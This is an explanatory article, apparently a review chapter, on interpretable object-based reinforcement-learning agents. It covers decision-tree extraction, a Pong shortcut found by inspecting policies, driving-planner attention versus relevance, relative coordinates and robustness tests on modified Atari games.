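A program by itself clearly helped in only one of the four settings. Simplification, in which the agent replaces special cases with shared rules, improved the score in three. The same prompts should also keep the program shorter, which would help people read it. The full version was always best, but it used about two to three times as many computing resources as the version with only an English description. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the agent with only an English description also completed every level. All versions could still write small throwaway programs,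 so these results concern the value of a permanent model rather than of code in general. The games were public before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so the language models may have seen some of them during training.

A plain English description is even easier to read than Python, but nobody can run it against the recorded screens to find its errors. For someone who wants to check what an agent believes about a game, being able to test a program this way is a better reason to ask for one than the score.

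Scores on the public games no longer distinguish the methods. In an update to their study, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer language models, and every combination of model and method averaged at least 98.7. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100 for about $31 of computing, compared with $2,986 for Opus 5 less than four months earlier. A program still reduced the number of actions the two GPT-6.2 models took, and automatic repair did the same for the two Claude models. The Claude models wrote a program only when the system required it. Otherwise, a person could inspect only the agent's notes and actions.

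## What has inspecting object-based policies revealed?

A readable transition model shows what an agent expects to happen next, but people have to read the policy to see why the agent picks one action over another. Researchers have inspected the policies of several agents that act on object states and found flaws that good scores had hidden, most clearly in Pong.

### Named values on the way to the action

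Researchers first used concept bottlenecks, which force every decision to pass through named concepts, to classify images. One network predicts concepts, such as the colour of an object, and another predicts the class of the image from those concepts alone. In their 2024 paper on concept bottlenecks, Delfosse and colleagues adapted this to reinforcement learning. Their agents, which they call SCoBots (short for "successive concept bottleneck agents"), have one bottleneck for objects and another for relations:

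$$s_t \;\xrightarrow{\;\omega\;}\; \Omega_t \;\xrightarrow{\;\mu\;}\; \Gamma_t \;\xrightarrow{\;\rho\;}\; a_t$$

1. The object extractor $\omega$ turns the last frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$, with their class, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position. In the experiments OCAtari supplied this list, so it was almost free of errors.
2. The relation extractor $\mu$ applies a fixed list of functions to these objects. They include the distance along each axis, the straight-line distance, speed, velocity and the name of the colour. The results form the list $\Gamma_t$.
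3. A small network with two layers of 64 units learns by trial and error to choose the action $a_t$ from $\Gamma_t$.
4. Another program converts the trained network into a decision tree $\rho$, which then plays the game.

Fixed formulas compute the relations, so their values can't carry hidden extra information the way the outputs of a learned bottleneck can. A person can also delete objects, relations or actions that a game doesn't need, or use the relations to write an additional reward. Delfosse and colleagues call agents that get this help "guided".

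The agents trained on nine Atari games for 20 million frames each, with three random seeds per game. The baselines were ordinary networks trained on pixels with the same learning algorithm. The guided trees scored about as well as the pixel agents or better in most games, so the trees were worth inspecting.

In the game Skiing, for example, a decision tree steered the skier right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. This makes sense because the skier has to pass between two flags.

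### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the algorithm SCoBots use for the last step. VIPER fits a decision tree to a trained network's choices. Each test in the tree compares a number with a threshold.

Recordings of the network's own games are not enough for this. The tree makes mistakes, and these lead to situations that the network never got into. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

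1. The current tree plays some games. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. The program records every state and the action that the network would choose there.
3. It adds these examples to all the earlier ones and draws a training set from them, favouring states in which a wrong action is costly.
4. It fits a new tree to this set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. The weight of a state $s$ in the third step is

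$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

where $Q(s, a)$ is the reward the network can expect after taking action $a$, and $V(s)$ is what it can expect after its own choice. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, and the three possible moves have values of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. The weight is 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the values are 0.90, −0.70 and −0.80, the weight is 1.70, so VIPER draws this state 170 times as often.

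The weights make the trees much smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, while DAGGER, the older method it builds on, needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees still aren't the best possible for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted tree plays badly if no tree comes close to the network's behaviour.

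A program can check a tree of 769 nodes, which few people would read. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated such a check on a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A solver then searched for a starting position from which the tree could lose, and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The researchers added one condition at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses.

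The original network did not lose from that position, so converting it to a tree had introduced the fault. Inspecting an extracted tree gives only indirect evidence about the network. This is less of a problem with SCoBots, because the tree itself plays the game. The proof also required an exact transition model, which Bastani and colleagues had for the toy game but not for Atari Pong.

### The wrong paddle

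When Delfosse and colleagues followed the tests behind one of their decision tree's choices in Pong, they found the vertical distance between the two paddles where they had expected the distance between the paddle and the ball. The tree seemed to make little use of information about the ball.

This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, their heights had a 99.6% correlation. The ball also flickers, so Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may have been the more reliable signal. The tree had learned to rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but fails when conditions change.

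The agent could be following either the ball or the opponent's paddle. These two rules rarely give different moves in the real game, but they do in the invented Pong state from the beginning. The ball is at height 100, the agent's paddle at 96 and the opponent's at 90, with larger numbers lower on the screen. An agent that follows the ball moves down, while one that follows the opponent moves up.

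To test their interpretation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The tree's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of the pixel agents, which nobody had suspected of depending on the opponent. Importance maps (also called saliency maps) had marked the ball and both paddles, which had seemed sensible. The maps correctly located relevant pixels, including the opponent's, but they did not show how the agents used those pixels.

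Hiding an object is a rather crude test because it also gives the agent an input that never occurred in training. Delfosse and colleagues therefore also used a version of the game in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They count the results from both versions as evidence against trusting the maps.

To fix this, they deleted the opponent from the object list and retrained the agent. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent, and its average score in the normal game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before. The 769-node tree from 2018 had already shown that the agent doesn't need to track the opponent, since the tree's state contained only the ball and the agent's own paddle.

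People could see this flaw because both the state and the decision rule were readable. With pixels as the state, the tree would have compared the brightness of individual pixels with thresholds, and readers couldn't have interpreted those tests. With a neural network as the policy, readers could have seen from the object list that the opponent's position was available, but not that the decision depended on it. The experiment with the pixel agents shows that once someone suspects a particular shortcut, they can test for it in any agent, but people suspected this one because they had read the tree.

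### When the reward is at fault

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but she can earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. The pixel agents and the unguided SCoBots did not complete the level. The reward encourages punching monkeys, so their policies weren't broken.

Delfosse and colleagues used the object positions to write an additional reward for moving left or right, depending on the floor, and a small one for moving up. With this reward, the guided agents always completed the level. However, the reward more or less describes the route, and the pixel agents did not receive it, so the result doesn't show that trees learn Kangaroo better than networks. Nobody needed a tree to notice the original problem either, because anyone who watches the kangaroo for a minute can see that she never climbs. Watching an agent play Pong,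 however, gives no hint of which object it follows.

A reward made of readable terms can also go wrong. In Skiing, the first reward was based on the agent's horizontal distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. With a reward for speed added, the guided agents averaged −6,530 points, a human-normalized score of 0.83. The unguided and pixel agents did worse than random play.

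### Noisy positions and missing relations

Delfosse and colleagues imitated an imperfect object extractor by dropping 5% of the detections and adding random errors to the positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. The agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But they report this test only for the version whose last step is a neural network. A tree could be more sensitive, because a small error can push a value across a threshold and change the action.

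When the agents had to choose actions from object attributes alone, without the relations, the networks got noticeably worse only in Seaquest, while the trees got worse in six of the nine games.

A network can compute the difference between two positions itself, but each test in a decision tree uses only one number. If the tree receives this difference as an input, it can check whether the ball is above the paddle with a single test. Otherwise, it has to approximate the answer with several tests. In Pong, the paddle is 16 pixels high and moves over a range of 156 pixels. If the tree divides this range into bands as high as the paddle, it needs ten bands, each with its own threshold for the ball. The tree would be longer, less accurate, and hard to recognize as a rule about relative position. Choosing good relations, such as this difference, therefore matters more when the policy also has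 to be readable.

### Rules for single actions

Other researchers tried logic rules and equations in place of trees. NUDGE, from *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023), derives weighted logic rules from a neural policy, then adjusts the weights through more reinforcement learning. One of its rules for Seaquest is to fire right if the submarine is facing right and a visible enemy is to its right at the same depth. NUDGE can approximate the neural policy only if its designers supply enough suitable terms, which the taxi agent also required.

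INSIGHT, an agent by Luo and colleagues that learns object coordinates from the screen, represents its policy as equations. These equations cannot include logical operations, so they cannot express a rule like "surface if oxygen is low or all divers are on board".

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml et al., 2026) prints policies from all three systems to show how hard they are to read. The SCoBots tree for Pong has about 30 tests. Some test clear quantities, such as the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. Others subtract the ball's horizontal position from a paddle's vertical position, which has no obvious meaning in the game. Both numbers have clear names, so a readable state evidently doesn't guarantee that every test built from it makes sense.

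NUDGE's policy for Seaquest has 16 rules with 46 conditions. Its rules for evading an enemy upward and downward have identical conditions. Because the choice between them depends on the learned weights, a reader can't tell from the rules alone which way the submarine will go.

INSIGHT's equations for Pong fill most of a page with terms such as $0.59\,y_{\text{agent},1}\,y_{\text{agent},2}$, but they are still informative. Two of the five expressions don't contain the ball, and in the others its coefficients are at most 0.15, while those of the opponent's position go up to 2.8. If the inputs have similar scales, this agent may have learned the same shortcut as the SCoBots tree. Hiding the opponent would be an easy way to test this.

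### Readable rules that choose among neural skills

Emunds and colleagues concluded that rules for single actions become too complex to read. Their own system, NEXUS, uses rules only to choose among skills, such as "rescue divers". A separate neural network carries out each skill and learns from its own reward. The rules for Seaquest fit into four lines:

```
if oxygen is low or all divers are on board:  surface
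else if an enemy is close:                    fight enemies
else if a diver is available:                 rescue divers
else:                                         fight enemies
```

NEXUS reapplies the rules at every step, so the submarine can abandon a rescue as soon as an enemy approaches. All the skills learn from the same recorded play, including moments when another skill was in control.

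The researchers built three versions. In the "neural" version, a network chooses the skill. In the "symbolic" version, rules like those above choose it. In the "neuro-symbolic" version, the rules determine which skills are allowed at each moment, and a network chooses among them.

The language model GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules for the Atari games from the game manuals, and the researchers corrected the drafts by hand. Some mistakes were easy to see in the code. For example, one draft calculated the number of divers on board the submarine as six minus the number listed in the sea, so it would have counted the submarine as full whenever no divers were listed.

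A decision in Seaquest takes an average of 3 checks with the rules above and 23.56 with NUDGE. This comparison favours NEXUS because it counts only NEXUS's rules, not the networks that steer and shoot, while NUDGE's rules cover those actions too.

Emunds and colleagues gave all their agents object states and measured both score and progress towards the goal given in the game's manual. In the table, PQN is a standard neural agent without skills, and BlendRL is an earlier agent that switches between logic rules and a neural policy.

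| Agent | Seaquest, score | Seaquest, divers | Kangaroo, score | Kangaroo, level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 950 | 47% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 1,889 | 71% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 1,030 | 84% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 | 10.8 | 909 | 86% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 1,522 | 110% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 1,956 | 102% |

(Values above 100% presumably mean that the agent went on to the next level.)

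The readable rules did not lower the score in Seaquest, and they brought the agents closer to the real goal in both games. In Kangaroo, the neural version scored more points but completed less of the level. BlendRL did even better on both goals, which Emunds and colleagues attribute to its extensive hand-written logic. NEXUS also used much human knowledge in the choice of skills and rewards.

Much of the behaviour remains opaque. The rules show why a skill is active, and its reward shows what the researchers trained it to do, but nobody can read how the skill chooses a particular movement. In the neuro-symbolic version, the choice among the allowed skills is also hidden, and scores dropped notably when the researchers replaced it with a random choice. They have not yet tested whether people understand the agents better.

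The names of the skills could also mislead a reader. "Rescue divers" describes the reward, but the skill's network may earn that reward through a shortcut. In Pong, a skill called "return the ball" could follow the opponent's paddle, and the rule that activates it would still look reasonable. NEXUS's rules are short because they leave out how each skill chooses its actions, which is where Delfosse and colleagues found the flaw.

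### Driving with a list of objects

Object states have also exposed shortcuts in simulated driving policies, even though these were large neural networks. In *PlanT*, Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to plan a car's path from a list of nearby vehicles and route segments. Each entry has six numbers: two for position, two for size, one for orientation, and one for a vehicle's speed or a segment's place in the route. PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based expert program rather than from rewards.

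On a set of routes in the driving simulator CARLA, PlanT had a driving score of 81, while the expert and a similar planner that received the same information as an image both scored 77. All three had access to the true positions of the other vehicles.

Renz and colleagues proposed PlanT's attention weights as an explanation of its decisions. To test this, they had the expert program drive with only one vehicle visible to it. The expert kept 97% of its normal score when that vehicle was the one PlanT attended to most, and 29% when it was the nearest one.

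This shows that PlanT's attention usually finds a vehicle that a good driver should watch, but not that PlanT's own plan depends on that vehicle. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested the second question on more than 80,000 scenes with the newer PlanT 2.0. They removed one object $o$ at a time and measured how much the planned speed $v$ and the planned path changed:

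$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{|v_{\text{ref}} - v_o|}{2.0 \text{ m/s}},\; \frac{\text{average shift of the path}}{1.5 \text{ m}}\right)$$

Here $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the planned speed with all objects present, and $v_o$ is the planned speed without object $o$. They called an object relevant if $R_o$ was above 1. For instance, if removing a car raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 m/s, $R_o$ is at least 2.

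The limits of 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m come from a flaw in the planner, whose output depends on the order in which objects are listed. Reordering the same objects changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s in one case in a hundred, so smaller effects could be noise.

The table shows how well summed attention weights, the measure Renz and colleagues used, identified the relevant objects. Each column uses its own threshold for "high attention", chosen to give the method's best result.

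| Road | Found, if one object was relevant | Found, if two were relevant | Really relevant, if attention picked one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane, straight | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Attention tended to fall on the vehicle straight ahead, whether or not that vehicle affected the plan. At one intersection, it fell on a car that was already leaving and not on another that was crossing the planned path. As with the learned interaction graphs, attention was least reliable in the complicated scenes where people most need an explanation.

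Removing objects one at a time can miss objects that matter, however. If two pedestrians cross the road together, removing either one leaves the other, so the car still brakes and both are wrongly classed as irrelevant. This may account for some of the objects that seem to receive undeserved attention, but it is unlikely to explain error rates of 50 to 75%.

### Moving the cones

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for shortcuts in their planner, PlanT 2.0, by changing single entries in its object list and observing how the plan changed. PlanT 2.0 had the best published results for learned planners on several CARLA benchmarks, so weak overall performance does not explain the shortcuts they found.

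| Change to the scene | Planned reaction | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane or the roadside | Swerves as if they blocked its own lane | Too little variety among the obstacles in training |
| Cones removed, warning sign left in place | Does not avoid the sign | The cones were always there in training |
| Car turned by 10 to 15 degrees, with traffic approaching | Speeds up to pass the obstacle | The expert turned out only when the road was clear |
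| Car placed within 6 m of a parked car that is about to pull out | Drives on at 36 km/h | In training, the parked car had always pulled out earlier |
| Speed limit raised while a pedestrian crosses | Stops closer to the pedestrian | The limit serves as a clue to the car's own speed, which the state leaves out |

The third row closely resembles the Pong case. In the recordings, the expert's car was at an angle only when the opposite lane was free, so the angle predicted a free lane as well as the traffic did. In all four scenes that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, the planned speed jumped when the car's angle reached around 10 to 15 degrees, even though other cars were coming.

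Nobody could have found this shortcut by reading PlanT 2.0's 41 million parameters. The readable state let the researchers confirm it, but only after they thought of rotating the car. They got many of their ideas for what to test by watching the planner fail on test routes. A shortcut that causes no failures on those routes would be easy to miss, but it would be easier to spot in a readable rule like the one in Pong.

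The object list also shows what information the planner lacks. The original PlanT had no pedestrians on its list, because they did not matter in the benchmark used at the time. PlanT 2.0 includes them but leaves out the car's own speed. In preliminary experiments, adding the speed made the driving worse overall, even though it seems an obvious fix for the problem in the last row of the table. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to "causal confusion", in which a model relies on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't cause it. For example, a car's next speed is usually close to its current speed, so a planner can imitate the expert quite well by keeping its speed constant, but this fails when it has to brake.

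PlanT 2.0's list of object classes doesn't include fences. On some country roads in the simulator, oncoming cars cut into the lane while a fence runs along the right-hand side. The expert takes the fence into account, but PlanT 2.0 cannot, and it repeatedly crashes there. A person could have predicted this problem before the first test drive by checking the list.

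## Do object-based agents perform as well as agents trained on pixels?

Object-based agents can outperform agents trained on pixels, but the result can depend on how the objects' positions are represented. Object-based agents don't have to learn to recognize objects in an image, so they should have an advantage as long as their list of objects leaves out nothing important, such as PlanT 2.0's fences. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 13 Atari games. A transformer that received clean object coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen, had a human-normalized score of 0.54, while a network trained on the screen had 0.69. The same transformer reached 1.10 when the researchers measured the coordinates from the player.

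### Measuring from the player

Derstroff and colleagues choose one object, which they call the anchor, and describe all the others as seen from it. In the Atari games, the anchor was the player's own figure or paddle. For an object $i$ with position $p^i$ and velocity $v^i$, the new values are

$$\tilde{p}^{\,i} = R\,(p^i - p^{\psi}), \qquad \tilde{v}^{\,i} = R\,(v^i - v^{\psi})$$

where $p^{\psi}$ and $v^{\psi}$ are the position and velocity of the anchor. The matrix $R$ rotates the coordinates to match the direction the anchor is facing. The researchers left out this rotation in the Atari games, so there the formula only subtracts.

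In the game Asterix, the player moves along horizontal lanes and collects items such as cauldrons. If Asterix is in row 1, column 0, and a cauldron is in row 1, column 5, subtracting their positions gives (0, 5), which means the cauldron is in the same row, five columns to the right. The result is the same if Asterix is in row 3, column 4, and the cauldron is in row 3, column 9. In absolute coordinates, these two situations have different numbers, so the agent has to learn the right response to each or work out the subtraction itself. Velocities can be subtracted too. If Asterix moves right by one column per step and the cauldron moves left by one, the relative velocity is (0, −2), so from five columns apart they will meet within three steps.

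Moving the whole scene by any vector $b$ makes no difference, because the shift cancels:

$$(p^i + b) - (p^{\psi} + b) = p^i - p^{\psi}$$

The velocities don't change either, so the policy receives the same input and chooses each action with the same probability. This property is called invariance, and here it follows from the formula, so the agent doesn't need to learn it. With the matrix $R$, it also holds when the whole scene rotates.

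The researchers trained each agent on 40 million frames per game, with five random seeds, and took the objects from OCAtari. Besides the transformer, they tried a simpler network that receives all objects in a fixed order. The scores in the table are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. The last two columns show how much of its score each agent lost when the researchers changed the games after training.

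| Agent | Score | Loss when the picture shifts | Loss in modified games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Simple network, absolute coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates (ORBiT) | 1.10 | 1% | 4% |

The shift test moved the game slightly within the empty border of the screen, without cutting anything off. Agents with relative coordinates received the same input as before, so their small losses are due to chance.

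The transformer's score doubled with relative coordinates, even though they add no information and leave out where the player is on the screen. A person can read both lists equally well, but the frame of reference evidently affects how easy the same facts are to learn from.

The simple network gained much less. It receives all the coordinates at once, so its first layer can subtract one from another. A transformer first processes each object separately, and must learn to retrieve the player's position before it can subtract anything. This may be why absolute coordinates hurt the transformer more. This explanation would also fit the SCoBots experiments, in which small, simple networks mostly managed without precomputed relations between objects.

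However, the transformer treats the list of objects as an unordered set, unlike PlanT 2.0. When the researchers shuffled the list, the simple network lost 85 to 93% of its score and the transformer lost none.

### Thirteen games behind one number

A score of 1.10 suggests an agent that plays about as well as a person and much better than the pixel agent. The average scores for single games are less tidy:

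| Game | ORBiT | Transformer, absolute | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 213,542 | 10,848 | 2,800 |
| Gopher | 7,985 | 2,866 | 1,149 |
| Breakout | 330 | 323 | 205 |
| Tennis | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| Boxing | 90 | −11 | 92 |
| Pong | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| Space Invaders | 513 | 424 | 735 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,449 | 217 | 3,907 |
| Amidar | 195 | 105 | 578 |

ORBiT had a higher average than the pixel agent in only four of the 13 games, the first four in the table. The pixel agent was ahead in eight, and they tied in Freeway. Several of the eight gaps are small compared with the spread between runs, but those in Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man are not. ORBiT still has the higher overall score because its leads are much larger. Derstroff and colleagues say that a few games, such as Asterix, account for most of the difference between the gains of the transformer and the simple network.

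Relative coordinates lowered the transformer's average in two games, Pong and Kangaroo. In Kangaroo, a single lucky run explains the difference. The researchers suspect that Pong is harder without absolute positions. With absolute coordinates, the walls are always at the same height, so an agent can learn where the ball will bounce even though the walls aren't in its list of objects. Measured from the paddle, the walls move whenever the paddle does, and the agent can't work out where they are from the three moving objects. But the simple network scored 18 with both kinds of coordinates, so this can't be the whole explanation.

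### Foosball and Tag

The largest differences appeared outside Atari. In a simulated game of foosball (table football), an agent slides and turns four rods that carry eleven figures. The researchers used the ball as the anchor because no single figure represents the player. Five ORBiT agents each played 2,000 goals against each of five agents that used the same transformer but absolute coordinates. Of the 50,000 goals, the agents with absolute coordinates scored 73. A simple network that received the positions of the rods and the ball scored 330 against ORBiT.

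The absolute version was a weak opponent that also lost to the simple network, by 3,895 goals to 46,105, so the score against it makes relative coordinates look a little better than they are. The experiment compares frames of reference. It included no pixel agent, so it doesn't show whether objects are better than pixels.

The researchers designed the game Tag to test the anchor itself. The player chases a fleeing target around a square arena, among five distractors that move in the same way. Objects in Tag face a particular direction, so the formula includes rotation. If the player faces north and the target is three units to the north, the relative position is (3, 0), or "three units straight ahead", the same as when the player faces east and the target is three units to the east.

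ORBiT caught the target 22.4 times in 500 steps, and the transformer with absolute coordinates caught it 1.8 times. ORBiT did equally well when the number of distractors varied between none and ten, although it had trained only with five. The choice of anchor mattered a great deal:

| Anchor | Catches in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 |

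The agent hardly caught anything when its coordinates were measured from a landmark, even though these also stay the same when the whole scene shifts. So invariance is not enough, and the coordinates also have to describe the relation the decision depends on. In all these experiments, a person had to know which relation that was. The anchor is therefore a small piece of knowledge about the task, like the hand-chosen terms of the taxi agent, and the agent does badly if the designer gets it wrong.

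### Easier games that agents lose

Researchers usually test an Atari agent in the same game it trained on, so relying on a shortcut rarely lowers its score. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues released HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games for finding such shortcuts. Some modifications change only the colours. Others move objects or change their behaviour, and several of these make the game easier for a person. The agents play the modified games without further training.

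*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports that some deep agents score much worse when a game is changed. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. When the floes stood still, the score of a DQN agent fell from 2,409 to 41, and that of C51, a related agent, fell from 3,613 to 0. In a modified Freeway, all cars stopped at the edge of the screen, so the chicken only had to walk straight ahead. An agent trained with PPO crossed the road about 32 times in the normal game but only 7 times in the modified one, while C51 was hardly affected.

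Object inputs alone don't prevent these failures. The PPO agent given a list of absolute coordinates scored 0 on the empty road. In Pong, the researchers used the opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball, which had exposed the shortcut of following its paddle. The pixel agent's score fell from a perfect 21 to −4, while the score of the agent with the coordinate list fell to −21, the worst possible. Listing the opponent's position makes the shortcut easy for both the agent and the reader to find.

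In the tests by Derstroff and colleagues, relative coordinates protected the agents from some of these failures. When the opponent in Pong was invisible, the scores of both agents with absolute coordinates fell from 18 to about −20, while ORBiT and the simple network with relative coordinates kept their scores. However, the pixel agent also kept its score of 17, which contradicts the earlier experiment by Delfosse and colleagues, in which hiding the opponent reduced pixel agents to the level of random play. The pixel agent's score also did not drop in a version of Freeway with stopped cars. Whether an agent learns a particular shortcut seems to depend on details of its training, and each study used only a few runs.

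ORBiT lost 4% in the modified games, far less than the 30% lost by its version with absolute coordinates, but close to the pixel agent's 7%. These percentages compare each agent with its own normal score, so a weak agent can still appear robust. In Boxing, the transformer with absolute coordinates lost by 11 points on average in both the normal and the modified game, which counts as perfect robustness. The averages also hide the worst case, the second maze of Ms. Pac-Man, where ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214 and the pixel agent's from 3,907 to 466.

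### Masks in place of coordinates

In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) explored object channels as a compromise between pixels and lists. An object channel is a mask with the same layout as the screen, with a 1 wherever there is an object of a certain type and a 0 everywhere else. An agent for Pong could receive one channel for the ball and one for each paddle. An ordinary image network can process these channels without changes to its design.

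Blüml and colleagues report that the channels made agents substantially more robust to changes they had not seen in training, while keeping their scores in the original games competitive. Agents given both the channels and the raw pixels were more robust and learned from less experience than agents given pixels alone. But this combination is less useful for inspecting an agent, because the background can influence its decisions, which it can't do with channels alone.

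The 2025 study, by the same researchers, compared similar masks with pixels and coordinate lists. All agents in the table trained with PPO on 40 million frames of the normal game, with three seeds.

| Game | Pixels | One mask per object type | List of absolute coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96.3 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Boxing, new colours | −2.4 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
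| River Raid, new colours | 393 | 7,995 | 3,583 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,932 | 3,063 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 168 | 264 | 73 |
| Freeway | 31.8 | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 7.3 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

New colours ruined the pixel agent's performance in Boxing and River Raid but had almost no effect on the other agents, whose inputs contain no colours. This robustness depends on an extractor that still recognizes the objects after they change colour. OCAtari does, because it reads the console's memory. A detector trained only on the original colours might fail too, and would then give the agent a wrong list of objects.

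Even with this extractor, a change in appearance could lower an agent's score. When the enemies in Amidar were replaced with pigs that behaved in the same way, the score of the agent with one mask per object type fell from 526 to 108. An agent with a single mask for all objects was unaffected. Presumably the pigs counted as a new type and appeared in a channel that hadn't contained enemies during training.

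### Mazes and rivers

In the 2025 study, the agent that used the coordinate list fell furthest behind the pixel agent in Breakout, where it scored 49 and the pixel agent scored 290. It also did badly in games with mazes or terrain, and scored about half as much as the pixel agent in Ms. Pac-Man. The list leaves out the walls, but that doesn't seem to explain the low score, because the masks leave them out too and the agent that used masks scored more than twice as much as the pixel agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* attributes the list's poor results to excessive compression, which removes the spatial layout. The comparison between the list and the masks is imperfect, because the list covered two frames and the masks covered four.

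Replacing absolute coordinates with relative ones closes part of the gap between object-based and pixel agents. In the 2026 experiments by Derstroff and colleagues, this change raised the simple network's score in Ms. Pac-Man from 2,399 to 3,643, close to the pixel agent's 3,907. In Amidar, another maze game, it raised the score from 255 to 347, still far below the pixel agent's 578.

An agent can learn the layout of a maze or river it can't see by trial and error, but this knowledge is useless when the layout changes. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river, and the masks don't show the banks. When the river became a single straight channel, the agent with the masks lost almost two thirds of its score, while the pixel agent, which could see the banks, lost 15%. Seeing the layout doesn't guarantee success, since the pixel agent failed in the second maze of Ms. Pac-Man even though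 it could see the walls.

### Is the comparison fair?

In nearly all these results, the object-based agents have an advantage because their lists and masks come from the game's memory, while the pixel agent has to learn to recognize objects from the same 40 million frames, guided only by the reward. That makes it more surprising that the agents given absolute coordinates lost. It also means that ORBiT's lead over the pixel agent in Asterix or Tennis isn't evidence that ORBiT would win with a camera and a real detector. Grandien and colleagues' agent, for example, played Boxing much worse with extracted objects than with true ones.

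Pixel agents can also do better than the 0.69 achieved by this one. By 2020, pixel agents using other algorithms and far more training had passed the human reference score in all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

ORBiT needs to find the anchor at every step, a weakness that these tests could not reveal. If a detector misses the anchor, such as Asterix, the agent has no relative coordinates for anything, whereas missing a cauldron makes only one entry wrong or absent. Derstroff and colleagues assume that the detector always finds the anchor, and they leave tests with imperfect detection for later work.

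In the 2025 study, training an agent took under two hours per game with a coordinate list, two to four hours with pixels, and six to ten hours with one mask per object type.

*SegDAC* (2025) describes an agent for eight robot manipulation tasks that divides the camera image into segments with pretrained vision models and turns each segment into a vector. The agent needed about as much experience to learn as DrQ-v2, an efficient pixel-based method, and handled visual changes up to 88% better than earlier methods designed for that purpose. This is some evidence that dividing the scene into objects can help even when the extractor makes mistakes. However, SegDAC's vectors have no named entries, so a person can see which segments the agent received but can't read what information the vectors hold about them.

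## How can one check that a readable state means what its labels say?

A value in a readable state can be wrong, it can be missing, or the agent can use it for something other than its name suggests. Each fault needs its own test. Suppose a state for the submarine game Seaquest has an entry called "oxygen":

| Question | Test | How the state could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value accurate? | Compare it with the true value | It reads 40 when the tank is at 10 |
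| Does the state contain everything the decision needs? | See how well an agent can decide from the true values alone | The oxygen is right, but the number of divers on board is missing |
| Does the agent use the value as its name suggests? | Change the value and watch the behaviour | The agent surfaces at the same moments whatever the entry says |

A state can pass one test and fail another. The Pong tree that followed the opponent's paddle had almost perfect object positions, and PlanT 2.0 crashed into traffic while using an object list that was accurate but left out fences.

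### Comparing values with the truth

In a simulator, a program can compare each value with its true value, which is how Luo and colleagues measured the errors of their object extractor. Outside a simulator, the true value is often unknown, but an engineer can change it by a known amount. For example, after someone puts a 1 kg weight on a sliding block, the estimated mass should rise by 1 kg. An estimate based only on how far the block slides would not change, which would show that the value labeled "mass" does not measure mass.

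A value can also track more than one property. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tested this by trying to predict every property from each value separately. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the properties are independent, a value that tracks only its own property should score near 1 for that property and near 0.5 for all others. In a toy problem with three independent yes-or-no properties, each value predicted its own property best but also scored above 0.6 for the others, even when the network had labels for all three.

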